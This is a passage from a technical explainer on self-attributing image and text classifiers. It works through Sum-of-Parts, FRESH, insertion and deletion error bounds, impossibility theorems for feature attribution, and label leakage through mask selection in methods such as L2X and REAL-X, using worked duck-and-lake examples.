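$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\, L_{\text{card}}$$

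The first term is the ordinary prediction error on the complete image. The second is large when the altered image gets a different label from the complete one. The third grows with the numbers in the second output, which favors a small subset. The constants $\lambda$ and $\xi$ weight the last two terms.

The loss encourages the subset to be sufficient, but nothing in the network's structure guarantees it. Because the loss's three terms compete, training may produce a subset that is smaller but insufficient. Bassan and colleagues found that the subset preserved the label for 99.28% of test images of handwritten digits, 90.43% of small photographs in ten classes, and 80.88% of ImageNet photographs. The method also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7 percentage points. It is much faster than the search methods they compared it with, producing a subset in about a ten-thousandth of a second rather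 than about two to four and a half minutes per photograph.

The ImageNet subsets contain fewer than one pixel in 200. Bassan and colleagues tested them by changing the other pixels with an adversarial attack, which searches for the most damaging changes, and limited the change to each pixel to 0.12, or 12% of the range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A lake is still easy to recognize after changes that small, so the subset may consist of a few pixels on the duck's head while the prediction still depends on the water. When they blanked the rest of the image instead, in the experiments on digits, the subset grew from 1.42% of the pixels to 23.69%.

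The more important difference from FRESH is that the label the engineer sees comes from the first pass, which uses the complete photograph, so the invariance proof doesn't apply. She could restore the guarantee by using the label from the second pass with the other pixels blanked, but that would be a different classifier.

| Design | What one term may use | Do the groups change with the input? | Is the output limited to the groups? |
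|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | one feature | no | yes |
| BagNet | one square patch | no | yes |
| FRESH | one subset | yes | yes |
| Sufficient subset training | the whole input | yes | no |
| Sum-of-Parts | one of several groups | yes | yes |

### Insertion and deletion error

You and colleagues argue that single features are too small a unit for images and text, and that several flexible groups are better than one group or fixed patches. They support this with a theory that starts from a known function $p$ and asks how well a set of contributions can describe it. Let the groups be $G_1, \dots, G_m$, with contributions $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$. For any set of features $S$, they define

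$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\, p(x_S) - p(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \,\Big|$$

$$\text{DelErr}(S) = \Big|\, p(x) - p(x_{\setminus S}) - \sum_{G_i \cap S \neq \emptyset} \alpha_i \,\Big|$$

*Insertion error* is computed by adding the features in $S$ to a blank input. The output should rise by the contributions of the groups that are now complete. *Deletion error* is computed by removing the features in $S$ from the full input. The output should fall by the contributions of all groups that have lost at least one feature. The total error is the sum over all $2^d$ subsets $S$ of the $d$ features.

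The smallest interesting case has two features. Suppose a network outputs 1 for waterbird only if it detects both a duck ($x_1$) and water ($x_2$), so $p(x) = x_1 x_2$, and the photograph has both. If we score the duck $\alpha_1$ and the water $\alpha_2$, the deletion errors are as follows.

| Removed | Drop in output | Drop according to the scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
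| duck | 1 | $\alpha_1$ | $\lvert 1-\alpha_1\rvert$ |
| water | 1 | $\alpha_2$ | $\lvert 1-\alpha_2\rvert$ |
| both | 1 | $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ | $\lvert 1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2\rvert$ |

No choice of scores makes all of these zero. Whatever the scores are,

$$(1-\alpha_1) + (1-\alpha_2) - (1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2) = 1,$$

and the absolute values of three numbers add up to at least the size of any sum or difference of them. The total is therefore at least 1. Giving each feature one half reaches this minimum, as does giving all the credit to the duck.

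If a single group contains both features and has a contribution of 1, removing the duck, the water or both breaks up the group. The explanation therefore predicts a drop of 1 each time, and the output does drop by 1, so the total error is 0. But the group is the whole photograph, so the engineer learns only that the prediction depended on everything together, which happens to be true for this network.

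### How fast the error grows

For larger cases, You and colleagues treat the search for the best scores as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a value that the total error can't go below. They prove such a bound for the deletion error of one long product, and for the insertion error of two overlapping products:

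$$p(x) = \prod_{i \in A \cup B} x_i + \prod_{j \in B \cup C} x_j$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are three sets of equal size that together contain all the features, and every feature has the value 1. The theorems give a bound that can be computed for each $d$, but no formula for how it grows. You et al. computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features, fitted exponential curves to them, and stated exponential growth as a conjecture. On DebugML, a website where they present the work to a wider audience, they call the exponential growth of insertion error a theorem.

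The conjecture is in fact true in both cases, and short arguments are enough to prove it. For one product of $d$ features, all the features play the same role, and averaging the scores across them can't increase the total error, so equal scores are as good as any. When $d$ is even, the best equal score is $2/d$, and the total deletion error is then

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1,$$

which is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty. The fitted curve gives about 185,000 for twenty features, which is very close, but 0.14 for two.

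The argument from the two-feature case also works for the overlapping products. Choose one feature from $A$ and one from $B$, and keep all the other features of $A$ and $B$. Each subset of $C$ then gives four inputs, which contain both chosen features, only the first, only the second, or neither. Adding the outputs with both features and with neither, then subtracting the other two, always gives 1 for $p$ and 0 for any sum of single-feature scores, so the four errors add up to at least 1. The groups of four for the $2^{d/3}$ subsets of $C$ don't overlap, so the total insertion error is at least $2^{d/3}$.

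This growth overstates the problem, because the total adds one error for every subset and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. For the single product, the average deletion error per subset falls from 0.25 with two features to about 0.18 with twenty. For the overlapping products it falls much faster. An explanation that gives every feature a score of zero has a total insertion error of $2 \times 2^{d/3}$. With 18 features that is 128, spread over 262,144 subsets, or less than 0.0005 each. The error is this small because the output is zero for almost every partly blanked input, but the explanation is useless because it assigns no importance to anything in the photograph.

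Single-feature scores fail here because of *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on another, although You et al. describe the barrier as one of correlated features. Correlation is a property of a dataset, such as waterbirds usually appearing on water, and the theorems involve only a function and one input. A network can have strong interactions between uncorrelated features, and a purely additive network can be trained on highly correlated ones.

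### Attribution error and prediction error

You et al. conclude from these bounds that models built on single features can't achieve high performance on data of this kind. That doesn't follow, because the errors measure how well the contributions predict the effect of removing features, not how often the model is wrong.

Their definition of a self-attributing network lets the weights depend on the whole input, so the model can give the duck's term a weight of $x_2$ and a score of $x_1$, and leave out the water's term. Its output is then $x_2 \cdot x_1$, which is correct for every input. On the photograph with both duck and water, its contributions are 1 and 0, and their total deletion error is 1, as it must be. The same construction works for any function, because a weight that depends on the whole input can equal the right answer, and the resulting model predicts perfectly without explaining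 anything.

A neural additive model can't do this because its weights are fixed, so the barrier does affect its accuracy. If it has to output the product itself, the same sum of four errors applies to its predictions, which means it must be wrong by at least a quarter on at least one of the four inputs. This error matters less for classification, where the score only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. For example, $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ is positive exactly when both features are present. How much accuracy a restricted model loses therefore has to be measured by experiment, as in the results on house prices above.

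### What a single score can't show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit. Its main theorem covers post-hoc methods that are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus a reference value, and *linear*, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. If the class of models is rich enough, then for any score for a feature and any behaviour of the output as that feature changes slightly, some model in the class has both.

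An example with one feature shows why. Let $x$ be the amount of water, and suppose a network's waterbird output is 1 when there is no water and 2 for this photograph. A complete method that uses the blank picture as its reference must give the water a score of 1, whether the output is still rising at this point or peaked earlier and is now falling. An engineer who wants to know whether slightly more water would raise the output can therefore only guess from this score.

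You et al. summarise Bilodeau et al.'s result as saying that linear models can't accurately capture very complex ones, and call their own result bleaker because it holds for simple functions. This summary misses Bilodeau et al.'s main point, that functions with opposite behaviour can have the same score. The results also answer different questions. You et al. take a particular function and show that no single-feature scores match the effects of every possible removal of features, while Bilodeau et al. show how little one can infer about a function from a given score.

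Grouping features doesn't remove the second limit. If the duck's head and body together contribute 2.8, we still can't tell whether a slightly larger body would raise or lower that contribution. The graphs of a neural additive model do show this, because they plot the whole curve for each feature, but they only work for models without interactions between features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit that applies across models. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. One might use mostly the duck and another mostly the water, and no single ranking of the two features would then be right for both models. An explanation that is faithful to one trained network may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the engineer retrains on the same photographs.

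### Groups that match the terms

In their positive result, You and colleagues prove that $m$ groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error when the model is a polynomial with $m$ terms, each of which depends on its own group of features. Each group contains the features of one term, and its contribution is the value of that term. The proof works because a term is a product, so it disappears as soon as any of its features becomes zero. After any insertion or deletion, the remaining terms are therefore exactly those whose features are all present.

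A single group is not always enough. For $p(x) = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ with all features at 1, suppose one group contains all three features and has a contribution of 2. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1, but the explanation predicts a drop of 2, an error of 1. Removing $x_3$ gives the same error, so the total deletion error is 2. With the two groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, each contributing 1, the total is 0.

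Groups also deal with the "or" network from earlier, which outputs 1 if it finds a duck, water or both. Written as a polynomial, it is

$$p(x) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2.$$

It has three terms, so the explanation has three groups: the duck with a contribution of 1, the water with 1, and the two together with −1. Unlike the single-feature scores, these contributions show that water alone would have been enough.

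The theorem allows any contribution for any group, but Sum-of-Parts does not. Its weights lie between 0 and 1, and it scores every group with the same predictor. To produce the −1 in this example, that predictor would have to give a positive score to the duck alone and to the water alone, but a negative score to a picture containing both. A sensible bird classifier wouldn't do that, so Sum-of-Parts can't produce the exact decomposition even with the right groups.

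The number of terms is another obstacle. A function of $d$ features that are each either present or absent may need as many as $2^d - 1$ terms. For a photograph of 196 patches, that is about $10^{59}$, while Sum-of-Parts uses at most 20 groups. You et al. acknowledge that too few groups, or groups that don't match the terms, leave some error. The theorem doesn't address how much of a real network's behaviour a few groups can capture.

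The proof also takes the right groups directly from the formula for $p$. Nobody has such a formula for photographs of birds, so a model has to learn its groups, and Sum-of-Parts learns them from the image labels alone.

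## Sum-of-Parts: learning the groups and weighting them

Sum-of-Parts takes an already trained classifier, freezes it so that its internal numbers no longer change, and uses it as the predictor. It then trains two parts around this classifier, the mask generator and a *group selector*, which sets the group weights. Suppose the engineer converts her bird classifier in this way, using the Sum-of-Parts paper's settings for ImageNet, and runs the photograph of the duck through the converted model.

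### Choosing the patches

The model cuts the photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A copy of the predictor without its last layer turns each patch into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the whole photograph. Training can change this copy but not the predictor itself.

The mask generator then uses self-attention to score every patch against every other. If $E$ is the table of embeddings, with one row per patch, the scores are

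$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(t \cdot (E W_Q)(E W_K)^\top\big)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned tables of numbers and $t$ is a constant that controls how concentrated the result is. The softmax works on one row at a time, so each row of $A$ contains 196 shares that add up to 1. The row for a patch on the duck's back might have large shares for the rest of the duck and small ones for the sky.

Each row could supply a mask, but 196 masks would be too many, so You and colleagues use 20 rows, from patches spaced evenly across the photograph. They blur the shares slightly so that neighbouring patches tend to end up in the same group. The model then keeps the 39 patches with the largest shares in each row.

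Nothing forces the 20 masks to differ. You et al. noticed that masks from the same attention head (the same pair of tables $W_Q$ and $W_K$) tend to be similar, and that more heads give more varied groups, but their ImageNet model has only one head.

### Scoring and weighting the groups

The model makes 20 copies of the photograph and sets the other 157 patches in each to zero. The predictor processes each copy separately and returns a logit $y_i$ for every class. It also returns a hidden state $z_i$, the list of numbers its last layer uses to compute those logits.

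The group selector uses these hidden states to set the weights. For each class it has a list of numbers $q$, which it compares with every $z_i$ to give group $i$ a relevance score $s_i$. This is *cross-attention*, because $q$ and the $z_i$ come from different sources. Before training, $q$ is set to the predictor's own last-layer weights for the class, and the selector's other learned tables are set so that they have no effect. The initial $s_i$ is therefore the group's own logit for the class, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. As a result, the selector at first gives the most weight to the groups that most strongly support the class, and a group that counts against "waterbird" starts with little or no weight in the waterbird score.

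A softmax would turn the relevance scores into 20 positive weights, and the engineer would have to look at all 20 groups. The selector uses *sparsemax* instead, which can produce exact zeros. It subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$c_i = \max(s_i - \tau,\ 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i c_i = 1$$

For example, three groups covering a duck, a lake and the sky might have relevance scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5. If all three got positive weights, $\tau$ would be $(1.5 - 1)/3$, or about 0.17. But subtracting that from the sky's score gives −0.67, so the sky gets a weight of zero and is left out when $\tau$ is recalculated. For the other two, $\tau = (2.0 - 1)/2 = 0.5$, which gives the duck a weight of 0.7 and the lake 0.3.

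| Group | Relevance score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| lake | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| sky | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

The model multiplies each group's logit by its weight and adds up the results. If the waterbird logit is 4.0 for the duck and 2.0 for the lake, the waterbird score is $0.7 \times 4.0 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 3.4$.

The landbird score has its own list $q$ and so its own weights. To see why one label beat the other, the engineer has to compare two sets of weights, and the same group can have a different weight in each. Suppose the lake has a weight of 0.3 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird". As in the earlier gradient example, adding 5 to both of the lake's logits would leave the predictor's probabilities for the lake unchanged. But with the weights held fixed, it would raise the converted model's waterbird score by 1.5 and leave its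 landbird score unchanged. The predictor's original training did not determine the overall level of the logits, so part of a group's contribution may not reflect evidence for one bird over the other.

### What a contribution means

The weights for a class add up to 1, so each class score is a weighted average of the groups' logits, although the model's name suggests a plain sum. If there are two groups and each has a logit of 3, the class score is 3 rather than 6.

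Removing a group therefore does not necessarily lower the score by that group's contribution. If we remove the lake's group from the example, sparsemax moves all the weight to the duck, and the waterbird score rises from 3.4 to 4.0. Including the lake lowered the score by 0.6, even though its contribution was +0.6. An engineer would be wrong to conclude from the positive contribution that the lake pushed the model toward "waterbird", but right to worry that the predictor gives the lake alone a waterbird logit of 2.0.

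In Sum-of-Parts, adding a group also takes weight from the other groups. The theory of insertion and deletion errors doesn't cover this, because it treats a contribution as the change that follows when a group is added or broken up.

DebugML gives an example from a 2023 version of the model. In a photograph of a goldfish, the predictor labelled the group with the highest weight (0.3398) "hen". Two other groups, which held most of the fish's body, had weights of 0.185 and 0.1554. DebugML points out that these two together outweigh the first, but the difference is only 0.0006, and the model's final label also depends on the groups' logits. The display is still more useful for debugging than a heat map of the goldfish score, which would not show that the predictor labelled part of the picture "hen". DebugML also shows the groups with a weight of zero and the predictor's label for each, so a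 reader can see what the selector discarded.

### Training without a gradient through the mask

Sum-of-Parts trains the mask generator and the group selector together, using only image labels, with no annotation of where the duck is. The selector is easy to train because a small change in a weight changes the output, but the hard masks again have zero gradient.

Instead of the straight-through trick, You and colleagues multiply each group's logit by a number that does have a gradient. This factor is the attention on the kept patches minus the attention on the dropped ones:

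$$\lambda_i = \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} A_{ij} - \sum_{j\ \text{dropped}} A_{ij}$$

If the 39 kept patches have 60% of the attention, then $\lambda_i = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Training reduces the usual classification error of the scaled sum $\sum_i \lambda_i c_i y_i$.

If a group helps the model reach the right label, raising its $\lambda_i$ lowers the error, so training moves attention toward the patches already in the group. If the group favours a wrong label, training moves attention away from its patches, and eventually a dropped patch receives more attention than a kept one and replaces it in the mask. The groups change only through such replacements.

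This signal is crude because it raises or lowers the attention on all 39 kept patches together, according to how the group performed. If a group with 30 patches of duck and 9 of lake does well, the attention on the lake patches rises too. The generator has to learn from other groups and other photographs that the lake patches weren't needed. With the straight-through trick, by contrast, the gradient passes through the predictor and differs from patch to patch.

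You et al. state that $\lambda_i$ lies between −1 and 1, but it can't fall below about −0.6, because the 39 of 196 patches that are kept are those with the most attention and so have at least 39/196 of it. $\lambda_i$ is still negative whenever the kept patches have less than half of the attention, and a positive logit then counts against its class during training.

For tasks where the model predicts a quantity instead of a label, You and colleagues multiply the error by the negative of the factor and leave the prediction unchanged. On ImageNet, they trained for one pass through the training images, which took about a day, and used the model from halfway through because it had already stopped improving.

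### Whether the factor remains after training

You and colleagues are inconsistent about where the factor $\lambda_i$ belongs. Their algorithm gives the prediction as $\sum_i c_i y_i$, and their main text mentions $\lambda_i$ only as part of the loss, but an appendix writes the final prediction as $\sum_i \lambda_i c_i y_i$. Their definition of fidelity omits the factor, and their claim that the model scores a perfect 0 by design is true only if the prediction omits it too. The factor is therefore most likely used only in training. The guide to their published code, *Sum-of-Parts (SOP) Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2024), lists demonstrations and evaluation scripts but does not mention the factor. An engineer who runs the code can check whether the prediction includes it by adding up the products $c_i y_i$ and comparing the total with the model's output.

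The answer affects the weights she should read. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 for the duck and 0.2 for the lake.

| | Weight | Contribution | Weight times $\lambda$ | Contribution with $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 2.24 |
| lake | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| total | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.62 | 2.36 |

If the prediction included the factor, the lake's share of the score would be 5%, rather than the 18% calculated from the reported weights and logits. The true weights would no longer add up to 1, and some could be negative. The model would still be additive, but readers would also need the $\lambda$ values to calculate each group's contribution. The factor would also give information another way to bypass the masks, because the generator computes attention from the whole photograph. The forest behind the duck could then change how much a group counts even if all 20 masks stayed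 the same.

If the prediction leaves the factor out, the reported weights are the ones the model uses, and the guarantee holds. But the model used for prediction then differs slightly from the one that was trained. In this example, the lake counted for only a fifth of its weight during training and counts in full afterward.

### How far the guarantee reaches

If we leave $\lambda$ out, Sum-of-Parts meets the conditions for invariance, because its masks are hard and apply to the photograph itself, and masked pixels are always set to zero. Any patch can still affect the output by changing the masks, as the forest did in the earlier example. The masks could even encode the label, and You et al. tested for this with a separate probe.

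A group's logit $y_i$ depends only on its own 39 patches, but its contribution is $c_i y_i$. Sparsemax sets the weight $c_i$ by comparing the group with the other 19. Suppose someone replaces the sky in the duck photograph with a flock of geese and the masks happen not to change. The relevance of the sky's group rises from −0.5 to 0.8, and its waterbird logit becomes 1.0. The sparsemax threshold becomes $(2.8-1)/3 = 0.6$.

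| Group | Logit | Weight before | Weight after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| lake | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| sky | −0.5 before, 1.0 after | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| total | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The contributions of the duck and the lake both fell, even though none of their pixels changed. So in Sum-of-Parts, a contribution is guaranteed to stay the same when its own group does only if both the masks and the weights are fixed.

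A group with zero weight can thus affect the prediction, but with sparsemax, changes to the sky don't affect the other weights as long as its relevance stays below the threshold of 0.5. With a softmax, every small change would. So the engineer can ignore small changes to a zero-weight group, unless its score was already close to the threshold. She can't treat its patches as unused, though, because the predictor processed them and the selector gave the group zero weight based on their content.

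For invariance, the engineer therefore has to count all 20 groups, including those with no weight. Together the groups contain 780 patches, counting repeats, and the photograph has only 196, so each patch is in about four groups on average. If the groups cover the whole photograph, every patch is in at least one of them, and she can no longer use invariance to rule anything out. The only guarantee left for the output as a whole is additivity. If the groups overlap heavily, more patches stay outside them, but she learns about fewer parts of the photograph.

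### How many groups, and how large

Each group requires a run of the predictor, so a prediction with 20 groups takes about 20 times as much computation as the original classifier. The Sum-of-Parts paper reports tests with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 groups on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. The error was 6 percentage points higher with 2 groups than with 5, and the gains levelled off beyond 5. The paper suggests that users could run 5 groups instead of 20 and save three quarters of the computation.

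Five groups may be enough to capture what the classifier does with a photograph, even though the theory may require astronomically many. The similarity of masks from a single head could also explain the result. If the sixth group is nearly a copy of the third, it can't add much, however many different parts of the picture matter. Running the same test with more heads would help distinguish the two explanations.

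You et al. also changed the size of the groups after training. As they cut each group below 20% of the patches, error rose more slowly for Sum-of-Parts than for the other self-attributing models. On a reading comprehension task, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, FRESH did slightly better than Sum-of-Parts at group sizes for which Sum-of-Parts had not been trained.

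### Insertion and deletion tests

The usual insertion test adds features to a blank picture in order of importance and measures how fast the class probability rises. The deletion test removes them from the full picture in the same order and measures how fast it falls. Neither works directly for groups, since a group has one weight and no order among its patches. The Sum-of-Parts paper therefore grows all the groups at once for insertion, in steps of 10% of the image and in order of attention, and shrinks them for deletion. The score is the area under the curve of the model's highest class probability, plotted as a fraction of its value on the full input. Its deletion test counts any wrong prediction as 1, the worst value.

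The Sum-of-Parts paper compares its model with existing self-attributing models and with converted post-hoc methods. To convert SHAP, for example, the researchers keep the 20% of patches with the highest SHAP scores as a single group and run the predictor on that group. Their version of FRESH for images also uses a single group, chosen by the transformer's own attention, and does not train a second network. They also repeat the tests, filling masked areas with a colour drawn at random from the photograph instead of black.

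| Model | Insertion, black fill | Deletion, black fill | Insertion, colour fill | Deletion, colour fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.930 | 0.109 | 0.910 | 0.106 |
| Converted SHAP | 0.878 | 0.421 | 0.909 | 0.524 |
| FRESH | 0.759 | 0.417 | 0.746 | 0.512 |
| BagNet | 0.626 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.228 |

Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion, so Sum-of-Parts leads on both. With smaller steps of one patch, it scores 0.890 on insertion and 0.014 on deletion. The Sum-of-Parts paper describes the results as consistent across these variations. Sum-of-Parts does rank first in each, but the size of its lead varies. With the colour fill, its lead over converted SHAP on insertion shrinks to 0.001, well within the error bars, and BagNet's score rises by a quarter of the scale.

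You et al. distrust the deletion test for models of this kind because it rewards reliance on a few features. In their example, a picture shows several flowers. A model that uses only the flower in the upper left corner scores well, because removing that flower makes its predicted probability collapse. A model that averages over all the flowers scores badly, because removing one barely changes its prediction, although its explanation may be just as faithful. They use this to explain why Sum-of-Parts had the worst deletion score of the twelve methods on the reading task, 0.949, against 0.710 for FRESH. They suggest that when one group loses words, another makes up for it.

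The argument is sound, but it also weakens the good deletion result on ImageNet. The ImageNet model has several groups too, so the same redundancy should have hurt its deletion score, but its score of 0.109 is the best in the comparison. If deletion measures how concentrated a model's reliance is, the score isn't evidence for or against faithfulness. Insertion has the opposite bias, since a model that needs only a few patches to be confident will score well whatever its explanation looks like.

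A simpler objection to both tests is that every model in the table predicts from its selected groups, so its contributions add up exactly to its output and the models can't differ in that kind of faithfulness. The differences in their test results show how confident each model remains when its groups are larger or smaller than usual. That is useful to know about a classifier, but the engineer can't use it to decide which explanation to believe.

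### Overlap with the object

You et al. also measured how well the groups match the object outlines in ImageNet-S, using one photograph per class. They used *intersection over union* (IOU), which is the area that the group and the object share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Sum-of-Parts scored 0.630, ahead of 0.511 for a converted gradient method, 0.464 for FRESH and 0.314 for BagNet. On the reading task, which compares the groups with passages that people had marked, Sum-of-Parts and FRESH both scored 0.176.

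The fixed size of the groups limits this number. If the duck fills half the photograph, or 98 patches, a group of 39 patches that lies entirely on the duck has an IOU of only 0.40. If the duck covers 20 patches, the IOU is at most 0.51. A single group can reach 0.630 only when the object covers roughly 13% to 31% of the picture. An average that high over about a thousand varied photographs is surprising, and it may depend on how You and colleagues combined the groups of each photograph, since their formula covers only one group at a time.

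A high IOU is a sign that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. If a classifier relies on the lake, a faithful explanation will have a low IOU with the duck. The blur may also account for part of the score, since it favours connected groups and most objects are connected.

A test with people gave a less clear result. You et al. showed each of 100 photographs to three online workers, along with the groups the model used for four different classes, and asked which class the model had predicted. The workers did about equally well with most methods, and the error bars were too wide to tell which method was best.

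### A study in cosmology

With cosmologists, You and colleagues applied the method to a network that estimates two properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter: its average density and how unevenly it is spread. The groups often matched either voids, large regions with little matter, or clusters, small regions with a great deal. On average, voids contributed 50.7% to the prediction of density and clusters 34.0%; for unevenness, the figures were 41.5% and 28.5%. Many voids had all the weight in their map. These weights describe what the converted model relied on, and they depend on how groups are labeled. A group counted as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels were very dense, and as a void if more than 60% were below average and the group as a whole was too, so one group could be both. You and colleagues also wonder whether voids get more weight because they cover more of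 the sky. The result for clusters has reversed since the 2023 version, when DebugML reported that clusters had higher weights for unevenness than for density. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model, but a cosmologist who wants to learn about the universe needs the finding to hold for both models.

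## How the choice of features can carry the answer

Suppose the mask generator in the engineer's bird classifier has learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It takes the whole photograph as input, predicts the label, and keeps one patch of blank blue sky, on the left for a waterbird and on the right for a landbird. The predictor receives only that patch. If the two networks were trained together, the predictor can learn that a patch on the left means "waterbird", and the whole model will be as accurate as the generator.

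Additivity and invariance still hold, but the explanation is a patch of sky, and the engineer learns nothing from it about why the model chose "waterbird". The position of the patch conveyed the label. This is selection leakage, which many papers call *encoding*, and it occurs when the choice of features carries information about the label beyond what their values contain.

### One pixel for ten digits

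Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that a published method, L2X, can convey the answer through its choice of features. L2X trains a mask generator and a predictor together and lets the user set how many features to keep. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels. Given only one pixel per picture, the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole picture. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe the chosen pixel as a black background pixel, so its value gave no information about the digit.

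A careful user could easily end up with this setting. Jethani and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and took the smallest one that kept accuracy within 5% of the full network's. This is a sensible way to get a short explanation, but it favours leakage when the two networks train together. They also prove that training which rewards accuracy and penalises kept features reaches its optimum by keeping at most one feature, if the picture determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. The generator only needs a different pixel for each digit, and it has 784 to choose from. Masks that keep 39 of 196 patches, as in Sum-of-Parts, could encode far more labels than ImageNet's 1,000, because there are about $10^{41}$ such masks.

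To expose the leak, they trained a separate classifier on images after removing each pixel with probability one half. Random masks don't depend on the digit, so this classifier can't learn to infer the digit from which pixels are missing. They then gave it the pixels that each method had kept.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
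| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Always answering "one", the most common digit in the test pictures, would score about the same as L2X's 11.4%. INVASE is another published method with joint training. REAL-X, the remedy Jethani and colleagues propose, trains the predictor only on randomly masked pictures, so the generator has to find pixels that help a predictor that has not learned any code. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the two networks jointly, and its masks encoded some ones and sevens by keeping only a few pixels or none. The 30-point gap between REAL-X and BASE-X in the last column is therefore good evidence that joint training is the cause.

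The same thing happened when the task was to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. L2X was right 75.0% of the time with its own predictor and 54.0% with the separate classifier, on a dataset where guessing gives about 50%.

### The mask shows the bird, but the water chose it

An engineer would notice if the generator selected a blank pixel, but other signals are harder to catch. Suppose the generator keeps the bird's head when there is water in the picture and its back when there is land, and the predictor has learned to label any head "waterbird" and any back "landbird". Every mask lies entirely on the bird, so the engineer would conclude that the classifier had passed her check, even though each label depends only on whether there is water in the picture. On the Waterbirds training photographs, this model would be right 95% of the time without using what the bird looks like.

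Sum-of-Parts is better protected against such a code because its predictor is frozen and can't learn that heads mean waterbirds. But leakage is still possible. In the earlier forest example, the predictor classified the duck's head alone as a landbird, although nobody had trained it to do so. A generator can exploit such existing responses by showing the parts of the bird that lead the predictor to the label the generator has inferred from the background.

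### A definition

Puli and colleagues turn the idea into a precise condition. Let $g(x)$ be the mask that the generator picks for photograph $x$, let $v$ be one particular mask, and let $x_v$ be the values that it keeps. Let $E_v$ equal 1 if the generator picked $v$ and 0 if it picked another mask. A person who looks at the explanation learns two things: the kept values, $x_v = a$, and the fact that the generator chose this mask, $E_v = 1$. There is selection leakage if the second fact still says something about the label $y$ once the first is known:

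$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

The choice of mask leaks the label only if two conditions hold for a set of explanations with nonzero probability: the kept values don't already determine which mask the generator picks, and the choice of mask adds information about the label. A generator that uses the same mask for every photograph can't leak because it fails the first condition. One that picks the mask based on irrelevant noise in the corner of the picture fails the second.

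If there is no leakage, the explanation predicts the label $y$ exactly as well as the kept values do. Here $y$ can be the true label, if the aim is to explain the data, or a label drawn from the model's predictions, if the aim is to explain a model.

The blank patch of sky is an example of leakage by *position*, where only the location of the selected values matters. Puli and colleagues give a medical example. A program explains whether a patient has pneumonia or a cold by displaying the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if not. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell the diagnosis from which one is displayed.

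In leakage by *prediction*, the generator works out the label and then keeps a feature that would suggest the same label by itself. For example, a review might read "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The generator can infer from "not great" that the reviewer disliked the film, but keep "terrible" because that word is more often associated with bad reviews. The explanation looks convincing, even though "terrible" describes the day.

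The hardest form to notice involves *control flow*, where one feature determines which of the others matter. Troponin is a blood value that rises when the heart is injured. If it is high, a heart scan is most useful for predicting whether a patient with chest pain will survive, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan includes useful evidence but omits the troponin value that made the scan relevant. In simulations, Jethani and colleagues drew eleven random numbers and used the last one to choose which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected this number every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, depending on the formulas.

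### Three bits

The smallest example of control flow from Puli and colleagues has three independent bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $c = 1$, the label $y$ equals $a$ with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of $a$ otherwise. If $c = 0$, the label follows $b$ in the same way. The mask keeps only the bit that the label follows, which is $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$, so it never keeps $c$. In the bird classifier, $c$ might be the presence of water, and $a$ and $b$ the look of the head and the body.

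Suppose we know that $a = 1$ but not which mask the generator chose. Half the time $c = 1$, and the label is then 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time the label follows $b$, about which we know nothing, so it is 1 with probability 0.5:

$$P(y=1 \mid a=1) = \tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

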